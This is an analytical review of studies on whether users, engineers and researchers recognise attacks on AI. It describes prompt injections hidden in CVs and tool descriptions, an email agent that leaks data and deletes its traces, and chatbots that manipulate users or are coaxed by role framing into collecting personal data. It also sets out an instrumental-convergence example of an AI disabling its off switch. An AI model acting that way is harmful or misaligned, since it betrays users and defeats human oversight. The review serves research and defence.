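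## Whether users notice an attack while using AI

It is unclear how many people could explain prompt injection, but there is more evidence on how they behave. Surveys have asked users what they let a chatbot read and do, which suggests how exposed they are. In experiments, researchers have given people an assistant that secretly works against them and recorded whether they noticed.

### What users let a chatbot read and do

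For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Kathrin Grosse and Nico Ebert asked British adults about habits that could make an attack possible. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 people on Prolific, a sample that closely matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. Just over a third used a chatbot at least once a week. The analysis covers 906 of these users, of whom 601 used chatbots at work and 763 in their free time.

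Prompt injection most often reaches a chatbot through material that the user did not write, such as a web page, a PDF or a picture. About 39% of people who used chatbots at work had given them such material, as had 35% of those who used them in their leisure time. An injection can also do more damage if the chatbot can take actions. Among work users, 24% had connected a chatbot to another program, most often office software, a calendar or email, compared with 16% of leisure users. Overall, 12% of work users and 8% of leisure users had done both.

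If the two habits were unrelated, about 9% of work users (0.39 × 0.24) and between 5% and 6% of leisure users would have had both. The real overlap is larger, since in each setting about half of the people who had connected a program also gave the chatbot outside material. The people with the most to lose were therefore not more careful about what they gave it. They were probably the heaviest users, who did more of everything.

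Over a quarter of the regular users, and about two thirds of those who had ever met a refusal, had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. They gave three reasons in nearly equal numbers: fun, curiosity about the limits, and wanting the information. One was writing a book with a gory scene. Grosse and Ebert count any such attempt as jailbreaking, whether or not it worked. The figure is therefore weak evidence of technical skill, since a user can rephrase a refused question without knowing the word "jailbreak".

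More than nine in ten of the same users said that at work they never gave a chatbot passwords, bank details or passport numbers. But 54% did not know that companies could use their conversations to train models, and another 10% or so believed that companies did not. More than three quarters were unsure whether they could opt out.

None of these habits is harmful in itself. For an injection to hurt somebody, the file must contain hostile instructions, the model must obey them, and the chatbot must have access to something worth attacking. A spreadsheet from a colleague counts as outside material in the survey, and nearly all such spreadsheets are harmless. Suppose that a user gives a chatbot 500 outside documents a year, that one in 10,000 contains an injection, and that 3% of injections work, which is close to the average in the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. The expected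 number of successful attacks on that user is

500 × 0.0001 × 0.03 = 0.0015 per year

or about one for every 670 users. The first two numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the second. Still, the sum shows how a habit can be common and its victims rare, and also why the habit matters, since ten million such users would suffer 15,000 successful attacks a year. Grosse and Ebert themselves noted that known attacks of this kind were still rare.

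Chatbot use has grown a great deal since the British survey. ChatGPT had about 100 million users two months after its launch in late 2022, and a later experimental study of compromised assistants reports more than 800 million. According to Pew, 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT in February 2024, and about half used some kind of chatbot by 2026. These measures differ too much to calculate a growth rate. The survey is also dated because many assistants now fetch web pages and emails without the user uploading anything, so people may often expose a chatbot to outside material without realizing it.

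### The HAT-Lab experiment

The most direct evidence on whether people notice a hijacked assistant comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). (This is not the Carnegie Mellon team that asked people to imagine AI mistakes.) The researchers built a platform, HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), and recruited 303 people through Prolific to do ordinary work with AI agents. Each person did three of nine tasks, and the researchers had planted an attack in every task.

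One task is based on the example of the recruiter with the doctored CV. The participant plays a manager who must choose the best candidate for a job, using a job description and a set of CVs in PDF. One PDF contains invisible text instructing the agent to credit that candidate with a superior education and extensive experience in mathematics, a priority in the job description. The only clue is that the agent praises qualifications the visible CV does not support, so the participant has to compare the agent's output with the CV to find it. Participants then fill in a questionnaire on whether anything in the agent's output seemed "unusual or questionable", and if so, what.

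Other attacks varied in how easy they were to notice. An agent writing cover letters spelled "University" as "Universität", which any careful reader could see. A travel agent added ten dollars to one taxi firm's fare because someone had tampered with the description of a rival firm's booking tool. Participants could not have caught this without another source for the fare. An email agent sent personal information to a stranger, then deleted both the stranger's request and its own reply. People who missed this attack may have been careless, or there may have been very little left to notice.

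Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Some saw a notice about possible risks once, at the start. Others saw a small icon and a reminder beside every reply. The rest saw a dialog box whenever the agent's output was suspicious, and had to acknowledge it before continuing.

With the one-time notice, participants noticed something odd in 8.6% of cases and correctly described the attack in 2.7%. Only 24% remembered seeing the notice, so this condition was close to having no warning. The reminder raised noticing to 20%. Even with the interrupting alert, a dialog box that pointed out suspicious output, participants noticed something odd in only 25% of cases and correctly described the attack in 17%.

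The alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. The share of people who noticed the attack rose from 6% to 40% in the cover letter task, but only from 9% to 15% in the email task. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking, because rereading a letter takes a moment and working out whether an email exchange is genuine takes much longer. That is plausible, but the missing evidence in the email task would also limit the alert's effect. The comparison is rough because only about 20 people did each task with the alert.

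### Confidence and expertise

Before they started, 75% of participants felt confident that they could spot problems in AI output, but their confidence did not predict how well they did. The more confident participants noticed something in 8.0% of cases and the less confident in 8.9%, a difference well within chance. However, the confidence question was about errors and unexpected behaviour, not attacks, and someone who is good at catching a wrong date may still be very bad at catching one that an attacker planted.

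IT professionals, who made up 39% of the sample, did no better than other participants. They noticed something odd in 6.8% of cases with the one-time notice, compared with 9.6% for the others, and were three or four points behind under the stronger warnings. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and think specialists focus on the quality of the agent's work and assume the process behind it is sound.

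It is safe to conclude that technical experience did not protect people, which is surprising in itself, but not that it made them worse at noticing attacks. Gaps of three or four percentage points are too small to distinguish from chance in groups of this size. The most striking result comes from a programming task in which the agent recommended a malicious software package. No IT professional noticed, compared with 8.1% of the other participants. Those percentages fit 0 of 22 people and 3 of 37, so the gap would have shrunk by more than half if a single professional had noticed.

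Participants who found the agent's output inconsistent with their expectations noticed something odd in 24% of cases, compared with 7% for the rest, and those who put little trust in the output noticed about as often. Li and colleagues treat these attitudes as predictors and recommend a "security mindset" of healthy suspicion. But participants rated consistency and trust after finishing the task, so noticing the attack may have caused the suspicion. Anyone who had just seen "Universität" in an English cover letter would naturally rate the output lower on both.

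Attitudes recorded beforehand are better evidence, but the results conflict. In one analysis, people who noticed an attack had started out with less trust in AI, while in another, initial trust made no difference to whether people noticed.

### How reliable the HAT-Lab figures are

The paper's method section reports balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The paper also reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack, but gives the overall rate as 14.1%.

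Most of this can be untangled with arithmetic. A rate of 8.6% cannot be a share of 183 people, because 15 people would be 8.2% and 16 would be 8.7%. But each person did three tasks, which makes 549 attempts, and 47 out of 549 is 8.6%. The other rates fit attempts as well:

| Warning | People | Task attempts | Attempts in which something seemed odd | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 183 | 549 | 47 | 8.6% |
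| Reminder beside every reply | 60 | 180 | 36 | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 180 | 45 | 25.0% |
| All | 303 | 909 | 128 | 14.1% |

The counts in this table are reconstructed from the percentages. They reproduce the overall rate exactly, whereas balanced groups would have given nearly 18%. So the unequal sizes are almost certainly the real ones, 14.1% is a share of attempts, and 28% is the share of people who noticed something at least once in three tries. The paper's abstract is therefore misleading when it says that only 8.6% of participants perceived the attacks, because 8.6% is the share of attempts with the weakest warning in which the attack was noticed.

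The unequal group sizes also cast some doubt on the comparison between warnings. Random assignment would hardly ever produce one group of 183 people and others of 60 each unless the researchers had planned it, and the paper describes no such plan. If they recruited the large group at a different time, its members may have differed from the rest. The 16-point gap between the notice and the alert is still unlikely to be chance, since it is about 2.7 times the standard error even if each person is counted only once. The five-point gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be chance.

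A more serious weakness is that every task contained an attack, so nobody knows how often participants would have called an honest agent's output odd. The study also counted "unsure" as noticing. Overclaiming tests address this problem by including invented items. If people who saw the alert would also have answered "yes" or "unsure" for 20% of clean outputs, a hit rate of 25% would give an accuracy (d′) of only 0.17, barely better than guessing. If they would have done so for 2% of clean outputs, it would be 1.38. The alert may have improved people's judgement or just made them more suspicious. The rise in correct descriptions from 2.7% to 17% is better evidence that it helped, although the alert could have given some people part of the answer.

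Another doubt is that the questionnaires may have inflated the 8.6% rate. The one for the cover letter task first asks whether anything seemed odd, then reveals that invisible text had manipulated a letter and asks how serious that is. If participants filled in such a form after each task, they began the second and third tasks knowing that the agents might be compromised, and the true rate for unsuspecting people would be lower. A separate rate for each participant's first task would settle the matter.

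### The claim that experience teaches caution

Li and colleagues also propose HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", in which people learn from harmless attacks. They report that, in the groups with the reminder and the alert, over 90% of participants who noticed an attack said they would be more cautious with AI agents in future. The paper's introduction, however, attributes this result to "deceived" users, who would be the people who did not notice.

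This is weak evidence of learning. Only 85 people in the whole study noticed anything, and they were not typical. Of these, 81% had known about or experienced problems with AI before, compared with 65% of those who noticed nothing, so some were probably more cautious to begin with. They answered the question about caution just after an experiment about AI going wrong, when "yes" was the obvious reply. No comparison group did the same tasks without attacks, and the researchers did not test anyone again later.

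Many of the people who missed the attacks seem to have come away trusting AI agents more than before, especially under the stronger warnings. One IT professional said that the alerts had improved their "overall sense of safety". The participants apparently took a warning system as a sign that someone was looking after security. Training with HAT-Lab might therefore make observant users more careful while making everyone else more complacent.

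### Chatbots built to work against their users

In HAT-Lab, an outsider turns an honest company's agent against its user. The company or person running a chatbot can also be the adversary, which is no easier for a user to detect. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested this with 502 people, who thought they were just trying out a chatbot. The study appeared at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference.

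The researchers wrote hidden instructions for four types of chatbot. One behaved normally. A second asked for personal details at every turn, and a third asked only after answering the user's question. The fourth responded with sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, promised confidentiality, and asked for details along the way. The underlying models refused to collect personal data when told to do so directly, but complied when the researchers gave them the role of an investigator building a profile.

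The two blunter versions collected the most information, but users noticed and resented them. Participants complained of irrelevant and abrupt questions, and one felt "interrogated". They rated these chatbots as riskier for their privacy, and some lied in response. The researchers could confirm 40 cases of false details, mostly by checking them against Prolific's records, and 33 of these involved the two blunter versions.

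The sympathetic chatbot collected less information than the blunt ones but significantly more than the normal one. Participants did not trust it measurably less than the normal one, and they were no more likely to report giving it false information. People seem to have reacted to the blunt chatbots' bad manners rather than to the attack, so an honest chatbot with the same manners would presumably have made them just as suspicious.

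Not every disclosure was a mistake. The details people gave most often were age, hobbies and country, which many would tell a stranger. Participants also knew that they were taking part in research, which may have reassured them. But over 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot gave some personal data, compared with 24% of those who were offered a more personal chat in exchange for filling in a form.

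Studies of commercial steering measure detection more cleanly, because the researchers know which products the chatbot was pushing. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book, which they could keep or exchange for a dollar. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a search engine listed sponsored books near the top, 22% of participants chose one, about what chance would produce. When the researchers instructed a chatbot to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61% did.

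Afterwards participants said whether they had noticed any steering and which books the system had favoured. Their detection score was the proportion of the books they named that really were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed nothing. With the persuasive chatbot, the average was 17.9%. It splits neatly into two parts:

0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

Only 22.3% of people noticed any steering, but 80.1% of the books they named were the right ones. This suggests people could tell what the chatbot was doing once they thought to question it, but most never did. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, detection fell to 9.5%, though the chatbot also became less persuasive, with 41% of people choosing a sponsored book.

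Telling people in advance and labelling the books "Sponsored" raised the score only to 35%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that some of the rest may have seen the labels but not regarded an openly labelled promotion as bias. More worryingly, 55% still chose a sponsored book, which was not reliably fewer than without the labels.

### Noticing an attack and resisting it

People can also resist a manipulative assistant without recognising the manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a manipulative script. At set points it flattered the user, favoured a brand, claimed human feelings, inserted unrequested content or gave harmful advice. Participants could flag anything suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative reply.

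A second program, shown as a cartoon dog, monitored some participants' conversations and warned them as soon as it detected manipulation. These participants followed the chatbot's slanted recommendations 54% of the time, compared with 72% for those without the dog. Yet they did not flag significantly more replies or report greater awareness of manipulation. Briefing people before the conversation did not reliably reduce compliance, and neither did making them write a response to each warning. With about 30 people per group, the study could have missed moderate benefits from these other versions.

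Participants who were better at spotting misinformation flagged more of the chatbot's tricks but followed its advice as often as other participants. Flattery was the hardest trick to catch. People flagged it 4% of the time and went along with the chatbot in 77% of cases.

In a larger experiment, detailed warnings made people more doubtful of a chatbot's intentions and reduced its influence on them. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a secret harmful aim, such as pushing someone with a question about money towards risky investments. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those who saw no warnings moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's position and rated its good intentions at 5.0 out of 7. Those who saw labels on manipulative replies,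 and could open an explanation of the tactic and the motive behind it, moved 3.3 points and rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.5.

Real users could not have had those warnings, however, because the warnings came from the chatbot's hidden plan, which recorded the tactic it was about to use. When two of the researchers tried to label 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier's labels barely matched theirs. Ordinary users could understandably miss manipulation that is this hard to identify. The experiment also did not test false warnings on an honest chatbot, so it cannot show whether the warnings made people more discerning or just more distrustful.

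Even when they could see the labels, participants challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages, and in about 40% they didn't resist at all. They were much more likely to dispute a particular claim or ask for something more specific, as they might with someone pushy but well-meaning.

Supervising an agent differs from talking to a chatbot because the user watches the agent work. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight web tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others. Each website contained a manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Participants avoided more of these designs when supervising. For the ticked box, the avoidance rate was 33% when they did the task themselves and 80% when they supervised. Across all 16 designs, avoidance was higher with supervision for ten,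 the same for four and lower for two.

They managed this mostly by stopping the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. They could do this without knowing that the page was manipulative. They reported noticing manipulation slightly less often than when working alone, though the study was so small that this difference may be due to chance. Their caution would not have helped them consider alternatives they never saw, and one participant remarked that the agent had clicked on a product before they had looked at any others. An attacker who wants the agent to choose a particular product could exploit this, as long as the agent's behaviour looks normal.

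Active checking does not guarantee detection either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing AI agents whose code contained silent defects, which cause no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. These defects were not attacks, but a defect planted by an attacker would look the same to the person checking.

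Showing users everything an agent reads would help only if they read it too. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) compared AI agents with 39 people working on the same web pages, which had malicious terms hidden in visible fine print. All but one of the 39 people consented to the malicious privacy policies.

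## What engineers, security staff and AI researchers know

IT professionals in the HAT-Lab experiment noticed hijacked assistants no more often than other people. But most IT jobs involve neither building nor defending AI systems. Engineers who train models, analysts who guard company networks and scientists who publish on AI ought to know more. Since 2020, several teams have studied what these groups know, mostly through interviews and questionnaires and rarely through tests.

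### The first studies of people who build AI

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, including large companies, small firms and government bodies. At each they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who was sometimes the same person. Only five of the 28 organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, the technique of training models on data. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer about protection, 22 lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction puts this at 25 of 28, but the detailed results support 22 of 25.)

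Many of the security analysts assumed that the free software libraries engineers use to build models, such as Google's TensorFlow, already resisted such attacks because large companies had published the libraries. That assumption is sensible for ordinary software, where a publisher can find a flaw and repair it for everyone. But an adversarial example exploits what a model has learned, not a mistake in the library, so a model can label an altered picture of a cat "not cat" even when the software does every calculation correctly.

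When the interviewers asked which single attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose data poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspected that Tay, the Twitter chatbot, had made poisoning memorable. One analyst thought attacks on AI looked "futuristic" compared with fraudulent emails and malware. Putting fraudulent emails and malware first was defensible in 2020, even if the analyst knew little about how attacks on AI work.

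In 2021, Boenisch and colleagues surveyed 83 practitioners and developed a score for their security awareness, which was low overall. The score combined attacks on machine learning with privacy and ordinary computer security, so it does not show which topic they knew least about.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at small European companies to describe and draw a machine learning project and explain where an attacker might strike. Of the 14 who described their background, nine had doctorates and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning. A test confirmed that the participants knew machine learning, but they were familiar with few of the attacks against it.

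The practitioners often confused attacks on a model with attacks on the computers around it. A participant might start explaining adversarial examples and end the sentence talking about cryptographic keys. This confusion matters because encryption keeps strangers from reading or altering stored data, but it doesn't stop an attacker from submitting a doctored photograph through the normal upload page. However, the practitioners thought about whole workflows, with several models and sources of data, while academic researchers usually studied one model in isolation.

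*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and was the largest of the early studies focused on attacks on machine learning. Of the participants, 82% said they knew about machine learning, 35% about security and 29% about attacks on machine learning. They read a description of each attack and rated how relevant it was to their work. Those who reported more prior knowledge, especially of attacks on machine learning, were more concerned about individual attacks. Knowledge may have caused the concern, but people whose products were exposed also had more reason to study the subject.

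Participants who dismissed an attack often explained that the way they used their model made it infeasible, so low concern did not always reflect ignorance. For example, an outsider can hardly copy a model by sending it thousands of questions if only its owner can query it.

Knowing about a weakness does not ensure that a company will fix it. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners in 2023 and found that a main obstacle was the practitioners' limited exposure to these attacks and to the tools for dealing with them. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two thirds of the 12 professionals surveyed thought the main drawback of security measures would be reduced model accuracy. Engineers who expect this may leave out a defence even when they understand the attack.

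None of these samples represents engineers in general, and the percentages are rough. Even if Siva Kumar and colleagues had drawn their 28 organisations at random, five out of 28 would be compatible with a true share of 6% to 37%. But gaps in knowledge in these samples are better evidence about the profession than a high level of knowledge would be, because people who take part in a study of AI security tend to know something about it. Ten of the 28 organisations were in cybersecurity. Nine people whom Grosse and colleagues approached declined after looking at the questionnaire, saying that they knew too little, had not come across the topic or did not find it relevant. If gaps were common even among those who took part, they were probably at least as common among engineers who never replied.

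These studies also predate the assistants that read email and run code. They cannot show how many engineers understand prompt injection today.

### Security staff and language models

Kakkad and colleagues published their comparison of industry and academia in February 2026 but recruited some of the professionals in it at a conference in 2023. They reported that concern about attacks on AI was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. That would fit the earlier interviews, in which people knew a lot about models but little about attackers.

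The evidence is very thin, however. Ten of the 12 professionals had worked with machine learning, so the comparison for work experience depends on the other two. Kakkad and colleagues also ran six such comparisons. The usual standard accepts a result if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time, but six attempts give chance six opportunities. A cautious threshold is therefore

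0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.008

The two results for security, at 0.017 and 0.035, both miss it. Only one of the results for privacy, at 0.001, passes.

The academic half of the study involved 15 students who were enthusiasts for security or capture-the-flag contests. Nine had learned about attacks on websites from such contests, and one had learned about attacks on machine learning. This suggests that the usual training for young security specialists had not caught up with AI. However, the students and professionals answered different questions, so the study doesn't show which group knew more.

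Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) give a fuller and more recent picture in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. They interviewed 25 staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for intrusions. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, averaged 79 minutes and covered 17 organisations. All the participants had already used language models. Near the end of each interview, the interviewer showed them definitions of five risks and asked how likely and how serious each was.

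| Risk | Meaning | How staff judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | People stop checking what the model produces | The highest risk in almost all interviews |
| Hallucination | The model produces false information | Critical, because an analyst might miss an intruder |
| Data leakage | Sensitive information gets out | Serious, but easy to prevent by running the model in-house |
| Model drift | The model gets worse as attacks and systems change | Manageable |
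| Bias | Skewed training data lead to skewed decisions | Opinions diverged, and many dismissed it |

Thurner and colleagues deliberately left attack techniques such as prompt injection and data poisoning off the list, but many participants brought them up. This unprompted recall is the best evidence so far that technical work brings awareness of attacks on AI. Some participants could also explain the dangers. One analyst warned that prompt injection could let an attacker take over a model completely and added that no reliable defence existed, which is close to the advice from the Center for Internet Security.

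Participants disagreed about whether a private system is safe. One engineer rated the risk lower for private applications than for public ones, while a member of a red team, whose job is to attack the organisation's own systems to find weaknesses, warned that a model on the company's own server was still a target. Private hosting prevents strangers from typing requests into the model, but they can still write the emails and some of the log entries it reads, which make up much of its material in a security operations centre. One participant's team had built a tool that used a language model to examine over 300 emails that had slipped past the spam filter. A criminal who expected such a tool could put instructions to it in an email.

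About half of the participants blamed hallucinations on missing context, and nearly all suggested giving the model relevant documents to look up, although only one reported doing so. More context often helps, but it also gives attackers more text in which to hide instructions. Missing context also doesn't fully explain hallucination, since a model can invent something even when given good documents. Thurner and colleagues caution that their participants, who were experts in security and not in language models, may have misidentified the causes of some failures.

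The staff misjudged other things too. One chief information security officer said that a technical system is not biased unless someone builds the bias in. Machine learning systems regularly pick up unintended bias from their data, and other participants had seen an example in a model that treated broken English as a sign of fraud. Participants also called unscrambling deliberately obscured malware an "unsolvable problem" for language models. exploit_agent's analysis of software updates suggests that this underrated the models, at least by 2026.

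Several participants knew that their own understanding was limited. One engineer who used language models every day admitted not really knowing what they did in the background. Over-reliance was the risk that worried the group most, yet a few said that they did not always check the output, blaming habit, fatigue and time pressure.

Thurner and colleagues found participants through their own contacts, LinkedIn and referrals, using a message that said the study was about language models. They turned away three people who had never used a language model. Security staff in general have therefore probably thought less about prompt injection than these 25 participants had. The researchers did not treat the number of people who raised a topic as a measure of its importance, so "many" cannot be converted into a percentage.

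### AI researchers and the arguments about AGI

An engineer can build excellent AI systems without having studied the arguments that a far more capable system might escape human control. A central argument is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal.

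Take a system that plans ahead and chooses whatever makes its task most likely to succeed. It has a 90% chance of success if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off, and there is a 20% chance that someone will. Its overall chance is then

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

If it disables the switch, its chance of completing the task rises to 90%. The same calculation applies whether the task is curing a disease or booking hotel rooms, so the argument does not require the system to be malicious or afraid of death.

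The argument holds only if the system pursues its goal consistently and gives little weight to anything else. If developers could make it value obeying a shutdown order more than those extra 18 percentage points, it would leave the switch alone. Some critics also doubt that existing systems have goals in the relevant sense. One researcher surveyed on the subject wrote that current language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

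That survey comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their familiarity with four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The table gives the results for six of the eight terms.

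| Term | Meaning | Had at most heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of different goals to lead to the same subgoals | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% |
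| Empirical risk minimisation | Choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | A way to represent how many uncertain quantities depend on one another | 41% |

Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% "had heard of" it, which leaves out people who had only heard of the term or knew a little about it.

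The results for ordinary machine learning terms make the gap look less specific to safety. Empirical risk minimisation is the textbook name for what engineers do when they train a model to make fewer errors on its data, yet 43% had never heard the name or had only heard of it. Some respondents may likewise have known the idea behind instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half agreed with the argument's conclusion that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. The survey also included no invented terms to catch respondents who overstated their familiarity.

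Field found that opinions formed two clusters. In one, respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. In the other, respondents saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop its own drives and resist control. The clusters describe tendencies, and many respondents held some opinions from each.

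People who knew the safety terms were less likely to see AI as a tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.30 with agreeing that AI could always be turned off, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in answers. This was the strongest correlation between familiarity and any of the main beliefs. Familiarity had almost no connection with whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the correlations ran from −0.06 to 0.09), and 77% of respondents thought they should be.

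Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But a handful of safety researchers in the sample could account for much of the link between familiarity and belief, since they also know the vocabulary of their field. Their published average scores are consistent with a group of just seven people, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship in which Field did the study. On the statement about turning AI off, they averaged 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, while everyone else averaged about 2.9. That difference alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.3 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with the statement. Concern may also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

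A much larger survey casts doubt on Field's explanation. AI Impacts, a project that studies the long-term future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, according to its *FAQ*. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median. A median can hide differences, especially when most people answer in round numbers, and researchers may have thought about the subject without knowing its literature. Still, if ignorance were the main reason for low estimates, those who had thought least about the subject should have given a lower median.

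### How many researchers put extinction first

In April 2026 *Nature* reported that only about 3% of AI researchers put extinction first among their worries. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) and is accurate for the question they asked. In June and July 2024 they asked researchers around the world an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They categorised 3,718 answers, of which 3.4% fell under existential risk. Malicious use was the most common category, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs.

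The category was narrow. A separate one, for whether AI would stay aligned with human values and under human control, held 4.0% of answers. Three more contained worries about superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency or meaning (1.0%). Adding all five gives

3.4 + 4.0 + 2.0 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 12.0%

The share whose main worry was advanced AI getting out of control in some way lies between 4% and 12%. The 12% is an upper limit because one answer could belong to as many as three categories and some of these answers were vague. Karanam acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that more people than the 3% worried about control or alignment. Karanam sorted most of the answers by hand, and another reader might have sorted some of them differently.

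Many people can think extinction possible even if few name it as their greatest worry. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts found that between a third and a half of researchers put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of mass disinformation could easily name disinformation as their greatest worry. Likewise, in The Argument's poll, few of the American voters who expected extinction called AI a priority.

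The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they could foresee the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. AI Impacts replies that the open survey had a response rate of only 4%, compared with 15% for its own, which paid participants and did not mention risk in the invitation. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6%. Both figures come from the same 99,516 invitations:

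7,595 / 99,516 ≈ 7.6% (people who started the survey)

4,260 / 99,516 ≈ 4.3% (responses that the researchers analysed)

The lower figure better indicates how many researchers the results describe. With so few replies, an unusual group of respondents could have shifted the results in either direction. Studies of engineers probably overrepresent the well informed, but the bias here is much harder to guess because people alarmed by the risk of extinction and people annoyed by talk of it both have a reason to answer. The 2024 answers also predate the news of summer 2026.

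More researchers named the public's poor understanding of AI as their greatest worry (5.4%) than named existential risk. Few named attacks on AI systems, since all security risks, both those AI creates and those it exposes, made up only 1.2% of the answers.

Newer studies that let experts choose several dangers from a list get higher figures for each. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 26.8%, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities in AI systems. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. Respondents agreed more in a national security survey that the Institute for Security and Technology ran from April to July 2026,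 in which 72% ranked adversarial misuse of AI among the top three threats to the United States.

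## How knowledge relates to concern, and whether the gap matters

Engineers who knew more about attacks on AI tended to worry about them more. A much older theory about the public predicts the opposite, that people fear a technology because they do not understand it.

### The deficit model

Researchers who study public opinion of science use the term *deficit model* for the theory that people resist technologies such as nuclear power out of ignorance, superstition and fear, and that they would agree more with experts if they understood the science. The term is mildly pejorative, but many scientists and policymakers have assumed something like the theory it describes. If the model applies to AI, the people who know least should worry most, and explaining how the systems work should calm them.

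*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested the model on 193 national surveys from 40 countries. It reanalysed the raw data to adjust every survey for age, sex and education in the same way. On average, people whose knowledge was one standard deviation above the mean (higher than about 84% of the population) had attitudes only 0.08 standard deviations more favourable than the mean. Knowledge therefore explained less than 1% of the variation in attitudes.

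The link depended on the subject. Between general scientific knowledge and general attitudes to science it was 0.14, but for genetically modified food it nearly vanished:

0.136 − 0.105 ≈ 0.03

The first number is the link between knowledge and general attitudes, and the second is how much weaker that link was for genetically modified food. The same sum for environmental science is slightly negative. Knowledge of genetics predicted attitudes to modified food better than general knowledge did, with a link of about 0.07. By analogy, knowing how attacks on AI work might relate to worry quite differently than general AI literacy does, but no survey of the general public appears to have measured this.

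Critics of the deficit model argue that trust in scientists, regulators and companies matters more than knowledge. Values matter too. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reviews research finding that, on some contested subjects, knowledge among conservatives or religious people is unrelated to attitudes or even goes with less favourable ones. Knowledge may also strengthen opinions in different directions. Allum and colleagues cite a British study in which high knowledge of agricultural biotechnology went with both strong support and strong opposition. If learning about a technology made half the population more favourable and the other half equally more hostile, the correlation between knowledge and support would be zero even though everyone's views had changed.

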